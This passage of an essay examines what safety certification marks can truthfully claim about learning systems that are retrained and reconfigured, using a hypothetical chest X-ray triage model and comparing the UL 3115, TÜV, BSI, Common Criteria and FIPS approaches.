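# What a safety certification mark can honestly claim about a learning system

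## How certification marks work and why learning systems strain them

A certification mark is a sign that an independent organisation, called a certification body, licenses for a product, service or organisation after finding that it meets stated requirements. One of the best-known examples is the letters UL inside a circle, which appear on electrical goods and fire extinguishers. Marks exist because the buyer of a fire door can rarely test it and the seller has a stake in the result, so a third organisation tests it and puts its name to the finding. The practice developed for manufactured goods with a settled design, such as switches, where next year's units should behave like this year's.

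A learning system lacks that stability. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and further training can change that behaviour before or after release. Developers retrain such systems, customers adapt them, and both connect them to new tools and groups of users. What can a safety mark on such a system truthfully claim, and for how long does the claim stay true?

A hypothetical company sells hospitals an image-triage model that checks chest X-rays as they arrive from the emergency department and moves those that seem to show a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. The current release is version 3.1. Every quarter, the company retrains the model on newly collected images and releases a new version. A hospital considering the model would like to see a safety mark.

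### What a mark asserts, and who asserts it

The shared vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint standard ISO/IEC 17067 gives guidance on certification schemes. The June 2025 draft of its second edition defines conformity assessment as showing that something meets specified requirements (ISO/IEC, 2025). A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, which can be as exact as a measurement with a tolerance or as loose as "safe to use". The mark covers only the requirements that were specified.

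That limit has had consequences. In 1894 the founder of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American organisation behind the circled letters, issued his first test report, on an asbestos paper. Its maker claimed that it was fireproof and nonabsorbent, and the tests confirmed the first claim and refuted the second. According to UL's authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), the work of UL and other fire-prevention experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and asbestos proved deadly to people who inhaled it. The finding that the paper was fireproof was correct, but nobody had stated a requirement about the effects of inhaling asbestos.

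Assessments are classified by who carries them out. The triage company does a first-party assessment when it measures its own model, even if it hires an outside consultant whom it controls. The hospital does a second-party assessment when it runs the model on its own archive before buying, because it has a user's interest in the product. A third-party assessment must be done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

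Testing also differs from certification. A test produces results, and ISO/IEC state that these pertain only to the items tested. Somebody must then review the evidence, decide whether it shows that the product meets the requirements, and issue a statement to that effect. Issuing the statement is called attestation. Attestation by the provider is a declaration, and attestation by an independent third party is certification. Unlike a test result, the statement can cover the entire object of the assessment, including units that no laboratory tested.

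Suppose a laboratory runs version 3.1 of a triage model on 4,000 archived X-rays and finds that it flags 96 per cent of the collapsed lungs. That result describes only those 4,000 images. A certification body that certifies the model based on the laboratory's report is judging how it will perform on images that have not yet been taken, and that judgement can be wrong even if the laboratory's result is correct.

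Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body examines the certification body or laboratory and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It does not examine the triage model. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of the German national accreditation body, explains this arrangement largely in terms of trade: if countries can trust each other's assessors, manufacturers need not pay for the same assessment twice. The paper also reserves certification for accredited bodies. The ISO/IEC definition is looser and requires only an independent third party, so a buyer who sees the word "certified" cannot infer that anyone has checked the certifier.

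A certification scheme is the set of rules for one kind of certificate. The rules specify the requirements, the assessment methods, the later checks (surveillance), the conditions for using the mark and any validity period. They also determine the certificate's scope, meaning which product and version it covers, for which use and against which requirements.

Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, an early book about UL, lists the mark's audience as officials, inspectors, contractors, merchants and the general public. He also describes a Brooklyn auction in early 1922 where electrical dealers bid ten dollars a hundred for a case of receptacles after the auctioneer assured them that the goods were approved. The buyer then found that the receptacles weren't on UL's list. The auctioneer had to offer them again, and the best bid was four dollars, so the supposed approval had accounted for more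 than half of the first price.

Still, the dealers were paying for something fairly modest. Brearley says UL's label certified "definite and adequate standards" and did not imply the highest quality a maker could reach. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself give the buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

### Boilers, fire extinguishers and the CE marking

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. A crack had gone unnoticed, the water ran low and the pressure rose. Prussia already sent officials to inspect boilers regularly, but the more liberal state of Baden had no inspections. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history page, 22 Baden entrepreneurs responded on 6 January 1866 by founding a company to inspect and insure boilers.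 They followed an English model, and TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine* lists the Manchester Steam Users Association as the world's first technical inspection association. TÜV SÜD, the Mannheim company's descendant, describes the founders as owners who preferred to organise their own independent inspectors rather than wait for the state.

Few boiler owners joined the association until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on all of them to do so and the association could hire its first full-time engineer, Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found design faults, wedged safety valves, and owners and staff who did not know how to run a boiler safely. On his second tour he had far fewer complaints. Binding common standards began to appear only in 1881, and until then the experts decided for themselves what a properly working boiler looked like.

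Isambert examined each boiler where it stood, along with the people who operated it, and he came back to inspect again, which has little in common with testing a sample. German car inspection, which the same associations took over, kept that form. Since 1961, a sticker on the rear number plate has shown the month and year the next inspection is due, so anyone can see when the approval expires.

Certification marks are needed because nobody can inspect every electric socket in a country. In the United States, certification of mass-produced goods grew out of the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where builders had run miles of new wiring close to flammable jute and plaster. Fire insurers considered refusing cover. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the installations, and later backed him in setting up a laboratory above a fire patrol station.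 UL Research Institutes' *Our History* gives $350 as the value of his starting equipment, 24 March 1894 as the date of the first test, and 1901 as the year Underwriters' Laboratories was incorporated.

The label came later, in 1906. In December 1903, more than 600 people died in a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, where the extinguishers turned out to be useless. Merrill described them as ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tin tube, sold for three dollars. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the label service partly to that discovery. Theatre owners needed a visible way to tell a working extinguisher from a fake one.

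Merrill's engineers saw early that passing a test was not enough, since the samples that passed would never go on sale. In Brearley's account, an engineer first visited the factory to check that it could produce the device in commercial form. A local inspector and the manufacturer then each received a handbook prescribing every check, and the inspector went through the first lot item by item before UL released any labels. Regular factory inspections followed, some unannounced. The manufacturer had to consult UL before changing the device, "even for improvement", or moving production to another factory.

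UL held the copyright in Brearley's book and Merrill wrote the introduction, which makes its praise of UL less credible. But one episode in it is good evidence for factory visits. A manufacturer with twelve plants under the label service thought UL's inspectors were superfluous because his own specifications were stricter than UL's. The inspectors found that some plants ignored his test methods and that none of his own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. Fixing these problems took three years. His design was good, but the factories were not making it properly, and only someone who visited them could discover that.

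The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) defines the CE marking on goods sold in the European Union as the manufacturer's own indication that a product conforms, though many buyers could take it for a certification mark. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, tells its members that they alone are responsible for the marking. Whether anyone outside the company has looked at the product depends on which of the Decision's procedures lawmakers chose for that class of goods.

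CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by two European standards bodies, describes the modules used to assess products under EU law. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production without an outside body. The other modules described here involve a notified body, which is a certification body that an EU state has designated for these assessments. Under module B, the notified body examines the design or a specimen and issues a type certificate, and a further module must then cover production. Under module G, it verifies every unit. For protective equipment in the lowest risk category, the manufacturer's own declaration is enough. For the highest category, a notified body examines the type and then either checks products at random intervals or assesses the manufacturer's quality system for production. Products in both categories carry the same CE mark.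 The EU AI Act draws on the same set of modules, with self-declaration for some high-risk systems and a notified body for others.

### From one type test to continuing checks

A certificate's value after the day of the test depends mostly on what the certification body does next. ISO/IEC 17067 sorts product certification schemes into types on that basis. The details below follow the 2025 draft of the standard. ISO/IEC (2026) registered the final draft, which is to replace the 2013 edition, for approval on 18 May 2026. In every type, the certification body selects what to examine, gathers evidence by testing, inspection or other means, reviews it and decides whether to certify.

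| Scheme type | What the certification body checks after certifying | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Nothing | The product type, on the evidence of one or more samples; later units fall outside it |
| 1b | Nothing | One whole batch, after tests on some or all of its units |
| 2 | Samples from the open market | Continuing production |
| 3 | Samples from the factory, and the production process | Continuing production |
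| 4 | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and the production process | Continuing production |
| 5 | As type 4, with audits of the management system in addition to, or in place of, checks on the production process | Continuing production |
| 6 | The service or process itself, and the management system behind it | A continuing service or process |

In type 1a, which consists of the type test alone, a laboratory examines samples that represent every unit made to the same design. In the draft, a type 1a certificate carries no right to use a mark, which ISO/IEC tie to either surveillance or the certification of a complete batch. The certification body may let the manufacturer cite the certificate when declaring that later units conform, but that declaration is the manufacturer's own claim, much as with the CE marking. A safety mark based on one round of tests with no later checks would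 therefore fall short of the guidance for ordinary products such as toasters.

Schemes further down the table give more assurance and cost more. Market samples can reveal what happened to a product on its way through the supply chain, but by the time a bad one turns up, customers already own the rest. Factory samples catch faults before the goods leave but miss anything that goes wrong afterwards. UL's early label service, with its factory inspectors and handbooks, comes closest to type 3. Type 5 combines all the checks, in proportions the scheme can vary, and ISO/IEC describe it as often used and well tried.

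Two other provisions matter more for the triage model than for a toaster. ISO/IEC give as one reason for surveillance that an object can change significantly over time, and they allow the surveillance to run continuously, for instance through automated monitoring. They also say that a scheme's rules include how far anyone may modify or update the object before it needs a new assessment. The draft contains no figure or test for that limit, so each scheme has to write its own.

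### What lets a few units stand for millions

Breaking a hundred switches in a laboratory gives a buyer evidence about the switch on the shelf only if several assumptions hold. Product certifiers seldom have to state these assumptions, because they hold for switches or a factory visit can ensure that they do.

The design has to stay fixed, which is why UL had a rule against unapproved changes. The clause that applied the rule even to improvements was its harshest and also its most sensible. The engineers had evidence about the device they had tested, not an improved version of it, and the manufacturer's confidence that the new version was better was a first-party opinion.

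The units have to be alike. Type 1a depends on samples that represent later production, and in type 1b the certification body can decide how many units of a batch to test based on how homogeneous the batch is. The story of the twelve plants shows how easily units can differ even when the drawings are perfect.

Testers also need to know how the product fails. Brearley describes UL's engineers as practical men who had seen many devices fail and knew what to look for. They put one batch of switches through 6,000 operations because they knew switches wear out with use. Isambert looked at safety valves because he knew what a stuck valve does. Testers choose what to test by listing the failures they suspect, based on earlier ones they have seen, so for a product with no such history the list is partly guesswork.

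Finally, the testers must be able to foresee how people will use the product. UL ran what it called "worst treatment" tests because it expected its goods to be used by careless people and in emergencies. Testers can do this for a fire door. People prop it open, slam it or paint over its hinges, and it may be exposed to fire. A determined engineer can test all of these in a week.

Ordinary software strained this arrangement before machine learning did. Copies of a program are identical, so in one respect software suits type testing better than any switch, but no laboratory can try every input. CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's former medical device directives, notified bodies would not accept product tests and production checks as sufficient for devices that contained software. They insisted on assessing the maker's full quality system as well, because they believed the only way to assure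 such a device was to examine how the company developed the software and monitored it after sale. The newer regulations no longer require this assessment, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen to rely on product tests and production checks instead.

So software assessors had already come to rely somewhat less on judging the software itself and more on judging the people who make it. They could at least assume that the program would stay the same until someone deliberately rewrote it.

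### Four ways the tested system stops being the system in use

Even if a certification body has tested version 3.1 of the triage model thoroughly and licensed a mark for it, four kinds of change can later make what happens in the hospital differ from what was certified.

The most obvious strain comes when the developer retrains the model. When a kettle maker swaps a thermostat, an engineer can point to the new part and rerun the tests that concern it. Retraining typically changes a great many of the model's internal numbers at once, and nobody can tell from them which behaviours have changed. Version 3.2 of a model that detects collapsed lungs might catch more of them overall than 3.1 but miss a kind that 3.1 caught, such as small ones in patients with pacemakers, and the higher average would hide the loss. The product no longer has a fixed design, and some of the testers' knowledge of how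 it fails no longer applies because they gained it on the earlier version.

The time needed for testing makes this worse. Underwriters Laboratories reports that in its early decades a test took from ten days to six months, and that the average in 1916 was one month. If the triage company submitted each version on the day of its release and waited a month for a decision, every version would be uncertified for the first third of its time on sale. If the decision took six months, the certificate for version 3.1 would arrive on the day version 3.3 went on sale.

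Customers can change the model too. A children's hospital might fine-tune version 3.1 (train it further) on a small set of its own images, because the original learned mostly from adults. If twenty hospitals do the same, twenty different models are in use under one version number. Factory surveillance would miss these changes, because an inspector at the developer's office would find an untouched copy of 3.1. Samples taken from the hospitals, the equivalent of market samples, would reveal them. ISO/IEC advise that an enforceable agreement should control the use of a mark, but the certification body's client is ordinarily the developer, so the hospital that altered the model's behaviour may not have signed one.

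Sometimes the model stays the same but its surroundings change. A hospital runs a configuration, which consists of a model version and its prompts, tools, permissions, filters and settings. For example, radiologists complain about false alarms, so the IT department raises the threshold for an alert, and more images of collapsed lungs wait in the ordinary queue. Later the department links the model to a language model that reads referral notes, with a written instruction to favour patients who have waited longest. Later still it lets the combined system remove images that look normal from the urgent queue. A file comparison would still show an exact copy of version 3.1, but the product now has a use that the testers never considered and can fail in a way that was impossible before.

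Kuch and Kirmes offer a partial answer by making the whole AI system the object of product certification and treating the dataset, model, software and hardware as components for testing and inspection. This rightly includes the threshold and the added tools in the certificate's scope, but it also means a hospital administrator with access to a settings page can quickly take the system outside its certificate by changing a setting.

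The last kind of change affects the people and data that the system meets, while its whole configuration stays the same. The hospital buys X-ray machines that produce sharper contrast. A clinic across town closes, and its older patients start arriving. Staff learn to trust the ranking and stop glancing down the rest of the queue, which removes a safeguard that the original assessors may have been counting on. If the certification body reran its old tests, version 3.1 would pass with the same score, because neither the system nor the tests have changed. Some of the dangers that Isambert found similarly lay in how people ran their boilers, and he could find them only because he went to where the boilers were.

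Kuch and Kirmes think the existing conformity assessment procedures can handle complex products, so none of this calls for a new kind. They think the procedures still need schemes written for AI and agreed ways to measure such things as bias in a dataset or the robustness of a model. They accept that a deep neural network is hard to assess directly, and they would rely on management systems and monitoring to make up the difference. They are probably right about the procedures, which have come to cover boilers, wiring and medical software in turn. But an agreed measure of robustness would show the hospital how robust version 3.1 was on the day of the test, not how long that finding holds for a product retrained four times a year.

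Whoever writes the rule on permitted change has to answer that question. For the triage model, a scheme owner could limit the certificate to version 3.1 in one configuration and for one use, and let it lapse at the next retraining. It could certify the company's way of working without certifying any particular version. It could approve a range of changes in advance, or publish a failure rate with the conditions under which it was measured. It could also decide that no safety mark is honest for certain products, a more tempting conclusion when customers can put the model to almost any use.

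## The case for certifying one version for one use

Testing bodies consider a mark on the hospital's triage model honest if the certification body states which version it assessed, for which use, against which requirements and on what date. Suppose the certificate reads "version 3.1, for ordering adult emergency chest X-rays, met these requirements on 3 June". This narrow claim covers only a past assessment of version 3.1, so it would remain true even if version 3.2 turned out to be worse.

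Robert Slone, chief scientist of UL Solutions, sets out this view in the company's interview *Building Trust in AI* (14 May 2026). UL Solutions carries on the certification work of Underwriters Laboratories. Slone says its role is to assess how a specific product or model behaves in a specific context, not to declare AI "safe" in a broad sense. A certificate means that one version of a product met defined requirements for one use case at one point in time. He adds that it does not make the technology free of risk or permanently approved.

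A claim this narrow has practical advantages. A radiology manager can check that it still applies by comparing the version number on the screen with the one on the certificate. The developer has to come back to the testers after each change, as UL's early manufacturers did. And the testers don't have to vouch for what a company they don't control will do next year.

### UL 3115 and its first two certificates

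UL Solutions put the view into practice with UL 3115, the Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products. The company published it on 31 October 2025 and launched a certification service three days later (UL Solutions, 2025). An outline of investigation is a set of criteria that UL Solutions writes itself for a technology with no established UL standard. Slone sees the company's ability to update an outline quickly as an advantage, and says something like UL 3115 may eventually become a full standard. For now, the same company writes the requirements, judges products against them and licenses the mark.

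The launch announcement listed what the assessments would examine: robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, the criteria also cover how the company collects data, keeps records, manages the product over its life and lets people oversee it. They apply to a single product, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI.

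A company submits a product, and UL Solutions assesses whether the product's safety measures suit its intended use and risk profile. If the product meets the requirements, it may carry the UL Mark. The customer remains responsible for design and operation. Slone says surveillance and recertification are key because the evaluation has to keep pace with change.

UL 3115 is horizontal, so one document covers many kinds of product, alongside whatever safety standards already apply to them. That makes it hard to tie the mark to a use. The hospital most wants to know how many collapsed lungs the triage model may miss. A horizontal document can require the company to set an accuracy target that suits the use and show that the model met it. But it is poorly suited to setting a limit on missed collapsed lungs, so somebody else has to, and if nobody does, the developer picks the number.

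UL Solutions (2026) announced on 12 March that the first two certificates had gone to very different products. Qcells earned one for an AI agent in the energy management system it makes for data centres. The agent forecasts generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates on-site equipment and advises the human operators. Omniconn earned the other for Platform 4.0, which links a building's sensors and controls into one system that monitors them, makes predictions and automates some adjustments.

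### What a review of documents can support

The March announcement described the certificates as "confirming trustworthy performance in mission-critical environments". Its headline called the programme an "AI Safety Testing Service", and its text said comprehensive assessments had confirmed the robustness and reliability of both companies' autonomous systems. Youngchoon Park, who runs the grid business at Qcells, went further, saying the certificate showed that people and agents optimising energy together "can be safe" and that this arrangement was ready for data centres.

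Two months later Slone described the work more modestly. He said UL Solutions was delivering these services "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Customers submitted documents showing how they had built their systems.

Slone was describing the service as it stood in May, and he did not say how his colleagues had assessed Qcells and Omniconn. UL Solutions may have tested those two customers' products, but it would be odd to test the first two and then stop, and the March announcement describes no particular test. Slone also said in the same interview that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with a service based entirely on documents. He may have meant that reviewers read the customer's own test results, or he may have been describing the method UL Solutions hopes eventually to use in full.

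The wording was still unsettled by the summer. UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) covers a talk in Seoul on 2 July in which Jason Chan, a vice president of the company, said the purpose of UL 3115 is to evaluate how AI systems behave in real-world operating conditions. That may describe the purpose fairly even if UL Solutions has not yet run a customer's system.

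A reviewer can truthfully conclude quite a lot about design and governance from documents alone. The documents can show whether operators have an override, whether the company knows where its training data came from, and who has the authority to withdraw a bad release. A good reviewer will also notice if the company skipped a test it should have run. On performance, though, the reviewer relies on the customer's own measurements. If a company reports that its demand forecasts were within 5 per cent of the truth, the reviewer can judge only whether the method was sound and the figures are consistent. The manufacturer with twelve plants showed UL's early inspectors how misleading documents can be.

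If the March certificates rested on the kind of evidence Slone described, UL Solutions could honestly have announced something like this: "We have reviewed the documents that Qcells submitted on a named version of its optimisation agent, for use in managing data-centre energy, and they meet the requirements of UL 3115." That statement would have been useful. "Confirming trustworthy performance" goes further, because most readers will take it to mean that an independent party watched the system perform. The announcement also omitted the version of the Qcells agent and gave no expiry date for either certificate. "Platform 4.0" names a release, but Omniconn could issue any number of updates before 5.0.

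None of this counts against the view itself. Slone's conditions for an honest certificate are good, but his employer's press release did not meet them.

### Tests, certificates and marks at TÜV and BSI

The German TÜV companies, which grew out of the boiler associations, have divided their services according to the evidence behind them. In November 2026 their trade association, TÜV-Verband, announced in the release *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that a joint certification programme would begin regular operation in 2027. Customers will be able to show which quality and safety requirements their systems meet in a specific use. The software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and a partner called CoPilot Pflege took part in the pilot.

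Customers will choose among three certifications, depending on the use and its risks. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes AI Core Check as covering basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, assessors look at the risks of a particular use and check, through documents and visits, how the provider limits them. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs, and is the only certification for which Hesse mentions testing the system's behaviour. Hesse argues that a certificate has to let people see what the assessors examined. By that standard the three names matter, because a buyer who sees only the letters TÜV can't tell whether the assessment included a site visit or a robustness test.

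TÜV SÜD, one of the companies in the group, already has its own mark for low-risk AI. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* gives the example of mobile robots that coordinate their routes around a factory. The mark uses test programmes written for each application. This is the opposite of UL's horizontal approach and better suits certifying one use. The drawback is that every application needs a new programme.

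BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, launched three AI assurance schemes in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The schemes differ in both their evidence and their results.

The biometric scheme serves the EU AI Act, which classes systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as high-risk. BSI is accredited to assess all three. Under the Act, an outside assessor examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and must run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. The resulting certificate supports the CE marking and is valid for at most four years for this kind of system.

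The scheme for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of independent technical tests. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers them to companies that have adapted such a model, and checks the model's outputs against defined, measurable criteria. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* describes the third scheme, which uses an ISO/IEC standard on AI risk and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to assess how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product. BSI mentions no certificate or mark for either scheme. Its overview of services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, labels both "Assessment" and lists an older service, AI Performance, under "Get Certified".

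That older service shows what testing a version involves in practice. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati (2026) describe the steps in *AI Governance and Assurance*, a set of BSI webinar slides. The client uploads its model, its dataset and the performance figures it claims. BSI runs tests to verify the figures, then issues a confirmation letter and a report, and the client can show an "AI Mark of Trust". The service handles tasks such as classifying images and recognising faces, with metrics that come partly from ISO/IEC standards. Its first customer was DeepEyeVision, a Japanese company whose system detects disease in images of the retina. Another was Corsight, which makes facial recognition software. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that BSI checked the software for bias and for how well it held up on degraded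 data.

All this goes well beyond document review, but a client may send a file of predictions instead of the model. BSI can then check whether the predictions match the correct answers, but it has not seen the model produce them, and the file does not prove that they came from version 3.1. The client also supplies the images. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment* says that the service evaluates whether the data are representative, which helps, but a dataset that represents the developer's customers well can still be a poor match for this hospital's patients.

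| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| UL 3115, as of May 2026 | Documents | Certificate and mark |
| TÜV AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements | Certificate |
| TÜV AI Risk Coverage | Documents, with checks on site | Certificate |
| TÜV AI Assurance | Selected properties of the system, by testing, in addition | Certificate |
| BSI, biometric systems under the AI Act | Quality system and technical documentation, with tests if the provider's fall short | Certificate that supports the CE marking |
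| BSI, large language models | Outputs of the adapted model, by testing | Assessment |
| BSI, risk management | How the company controls one product's risks | Assessment |
| BSI AI Performance | Model and data, or a file of predictions, by testing | Letter, report and mark |

Certification marks don't reliably go to the systems that somebody has tested. In May 2026 a product could earn a UL mark without anyone at UL Solutions running it, while a company whose language model went through BSI's tests received no mark. So besides the version, use, requirements and date, the certification body should state how it determined that the system met those requirements.

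### Precedents in cryptography, IT security and aviation

Computer security has used version-bound certificates for decades. The United States and Canada jointly run a programme that validates cryptographic modules, which encrypt data and manage the keys. A laboratory tests one version of a module, and the certificate lists that version and the operating systems and hardware used in the test. If a customer moves the module to a different operating system, the programme makes no statement about whether it still works correctly. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data, and NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected. Agencies therefore cannot rely on a new version, even a better one, until a laboratory has tested it.

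Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, also ties certification to a specific use. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. The certificate then applies to one release in one configuration.

A narrow claim can be honest and still leave out the danger that matters, as with the fireproof asbestos paper. Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002. The requirements behind it were written for a well-managed community of users who meant no harm, and called for protection only against casual or accidental attempts to breach security. Anyone who connected the product to the internet was outside those conditions. The certificate was truthful about the version and the configuration, but it was close to useless for many buyers.

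The closest precedent is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning. It applies to models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, and excludes systems that keep learning in service. The reasoning resembles that behind UL's old rule about altered devices, since a model that trains itself in flight becomes a design for which nobody has evidence of safety.

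These cases show that industries will accept certificates tied to a version and that buyers can learn to check them. They provide less evidence about the value of testing a learning system. A standard encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and message, which a laboratory can look up. A laboratory can't always check a system that reads X-rays this way, because radiologists disagree about some X-rays.

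### Security patches and monthly updates

The main objection is that software keeps changing. Suppose somebody finds a security hole in the code that version 3.1 of the triage model uses to open image files, and an attacker could use it to get into the hospital's network. The company has a fix within two days, but the laboratory has not examined the fixed version, so the hospital must choose between a certified system with a known hole and a repaired system without a certificate. If the company also updates the model every month, the hospital faces this choice every month. UL Solutions cited the growing number of devices that learn and improve through wireless updates as a reason for launching its service.

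The rules for certifying a fixed version can make it sensible to leave a known fault in place, as they did for the OpenSSL project. In December 2013 the project, whose free encryption software runs on many of the world's servers, announced that one of the random number generators in its validated module did not work at all, although it had passed the validation tests. The project decided not to repair the generator, partly because changing a validated module took so much money and effort, and planned to remove it altogether. The harm was slight, since evidently nobody had been using it.

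One reply from defenders of version-bound certificates is to draw a tight boundary around what is certified. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed servers across the internet in 2014, was in a part of OpenSSL outside the validated module, so administrators could install the fix without changing anything the certificate covered. The triage company could likewise have the certificate cover the model, its threshold and the code that prepares the images, but not the login page. This only works if the parts left out cannot affect how patients are ranked.

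For changes inside the boundary, the assessor can do a delta assessment, which examines only the difference between the old version and the new one. Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes an analysis of what a change affects. If the effect on security is minor, the certification body extends the certificate to the new release. If it is major, the product goes back for re-evaluation. The cryptographic programme has a separate, shorter route for fixes to known vulnerabilities. Aviation authorities similarly classify changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major.

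A delta assessment of the image-file patch could be quick. The laboratory compares hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anything in the file does, to confirm that the model file is identical to the certified one. An engineer reads the altered code. Then the laboratory runs its 4,000 archived X-rays through both versions, compares the scores image by image, and examines any images whose scores differ. If every score matches, it has good grounds to extend the certificate within days. Matching scores on 4,000 images do not prove that the versions would agree on every image, but the change is small enough for a person to read and understand, and the code review and test results support each other.

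Retraining changes nearly every score a little, and an engineer cannot read the change as he would read a patch. A delta assessment of a retrained model is therefore close to a full assessment. The laboratory can reuse the images it chose and the requirements it agreed with the company, but it has to run all the tests again and judge the new results.

The remaining reply is to keep the certified version and the current version side by side. OpenSSL's users can pair an older, validated cryptographic component with a newer release of the software around it. Similarly, the hospital could let version 3.1 order the queue while version 3.2 ranks the same patients in the background without affecting the queue. If the laboratory takes a month to test each quarterly release, the hospital gets every version a month late but never has to rely on an uncertified one. It also collects a month of comparisons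 on its own patients, which no laboratory could have provided.

This works only if the company keeps supporting the old version, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers may prefer to switch everyone over on the same day. It also doesn't help when the old model turns out to be dangerous. If 3.1 misses collapsed lungs that 3.2 catches, the hospital should move to 3.2 at once and do without the certificate for a while. The certification body ought to suspend the certificate for 3.1 as soon as it learns of the fault, so that nobody keeps the worse model for the sake of the mark.

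So the objection is much weaker against security patches than it first seems, but it mostly holds against frequent retraining. Four assessments a year are expensive, but a company that sells to hospitals might well pay for them. A company that retrains every night cannot wait a month for each decision, because the certified version would be about thirty versions out of date by the time the certificate arrived.

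## The case for certifying the organisation

A company that retrains its triage model every night could still hold an accurate certificate if the certificate described the company rather than the model. The certification body would examine how the company collects images, tests each new version, decides what to release and responds when a hospital reports a collapsed lung that the model missed. Its finding would still apply after version 3.2 replaced version 3.1, because it would be about these practices.

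Kuch and Kirmes, of the German accreditation body DAkkS, argue for certifying the organisation because they see a gap in otherwise adequate procedures. Without agreed measures for properties such as bias and robustness, and agreed thresholds for acceptable results, nobody can assess a deep neural network directly and reproducibly, so the assessor has to examine the organisation around it. They conclude that certified management systems are "the only trust anchor available" for systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

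Most of that argument holds up, though the word "only" does not.

### Why assessors want agreed measures

Countries accept one another's certificates on the understanding that assessors in Berlin and Singapore would reach the same verdict on the same product, but with AI their verdicts could easily differ. Suppose version 3.1 detects 96 per cent of collapsed lungs in men and 92 per cent in women. One laboratory reports a gap of four percentage points. Another compares the miss rates, 4 per cent and 8 per cent, and reports that the model misses collapsed lungs twice as often in women as in men. Both are correct, but the model passes if the limit is a gap of five points and fails if one group's miss rate may be at most one and a half times the other's. Until somebody settles both the measure and the limit, the verdict depends on which laboratory the company hires.

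Kuch and Kirmes want standards bodies to settle these things, along with the test procedures. They add that laboratories may need to test on the same reference datasets, perhaps synthetic ones.

The gap they describe was real in June 2024. That month's working draft of ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), written for people who design certification schemes for AI, listed 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to verifiability. An annex had a table with columns for describing each property and naming its usual controls, assessment methods and reference standards, but the drafters had not yet filled in any of the cells. They noted that a property would probably have to be removed if nobody could describe it in a measurable way.

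Published documents could now fill some of those cells. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists ISO/IEC documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks and treating unwanted bias.

Thresholds are harder to standardise. The JRC, the European Commission's in-house research service, warned in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the draft European standard on AI risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. A general level would be hard to set because the acceptable error rate depends on how a system is used. Radiologists might accept a miss rate in a model that reorders a queue that they would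 never accept in one that sends patients home. Standards may therefore never set thresholds for AI in general.

A threshold for a single use is still possible. A group of radiologists could agree that a triage model must find 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs in images they have chosen, and a laboratory could run the test this week. A hospital would learn something useful from it even if no laboratory abroad used the same images. Kuch and Kirmes themselves call for sector-specific schemes and list laboratory testing among the ways to assess an AI model. Assessors mainly lack a result that other countries will recognise, and such recognition matters more to an exporter than to a patient.

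### What a management system adds to a test

Kuch and Kirmes contrast neural networks with knowledge-based systems, whose rules an assessor can read. They are right that opacity makes assessment harder, but assessors can still test an opaque system. Doctors established that aspirin relieves pain decades before anyone could explain how. BSI likewise tests image classifiers without needing a theory of what happens inside them.

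Opacity matters most in cases the test did not cover. An engineer who understands a relief valve can work out what it will do at an untested pressure, but nobody can do the same for the triage model. A management system does help here, because it can limit the damage from a failure nobody predicted. The company can monitor the conditions in which the model works, restrict what goes into it and control what people do with its output. If a hospital buys new X-ray machines, for instance, the company might notice that the images are sharper than any in the model's training data, and ask the hospital to suspend the ranking until the company has checked the model.

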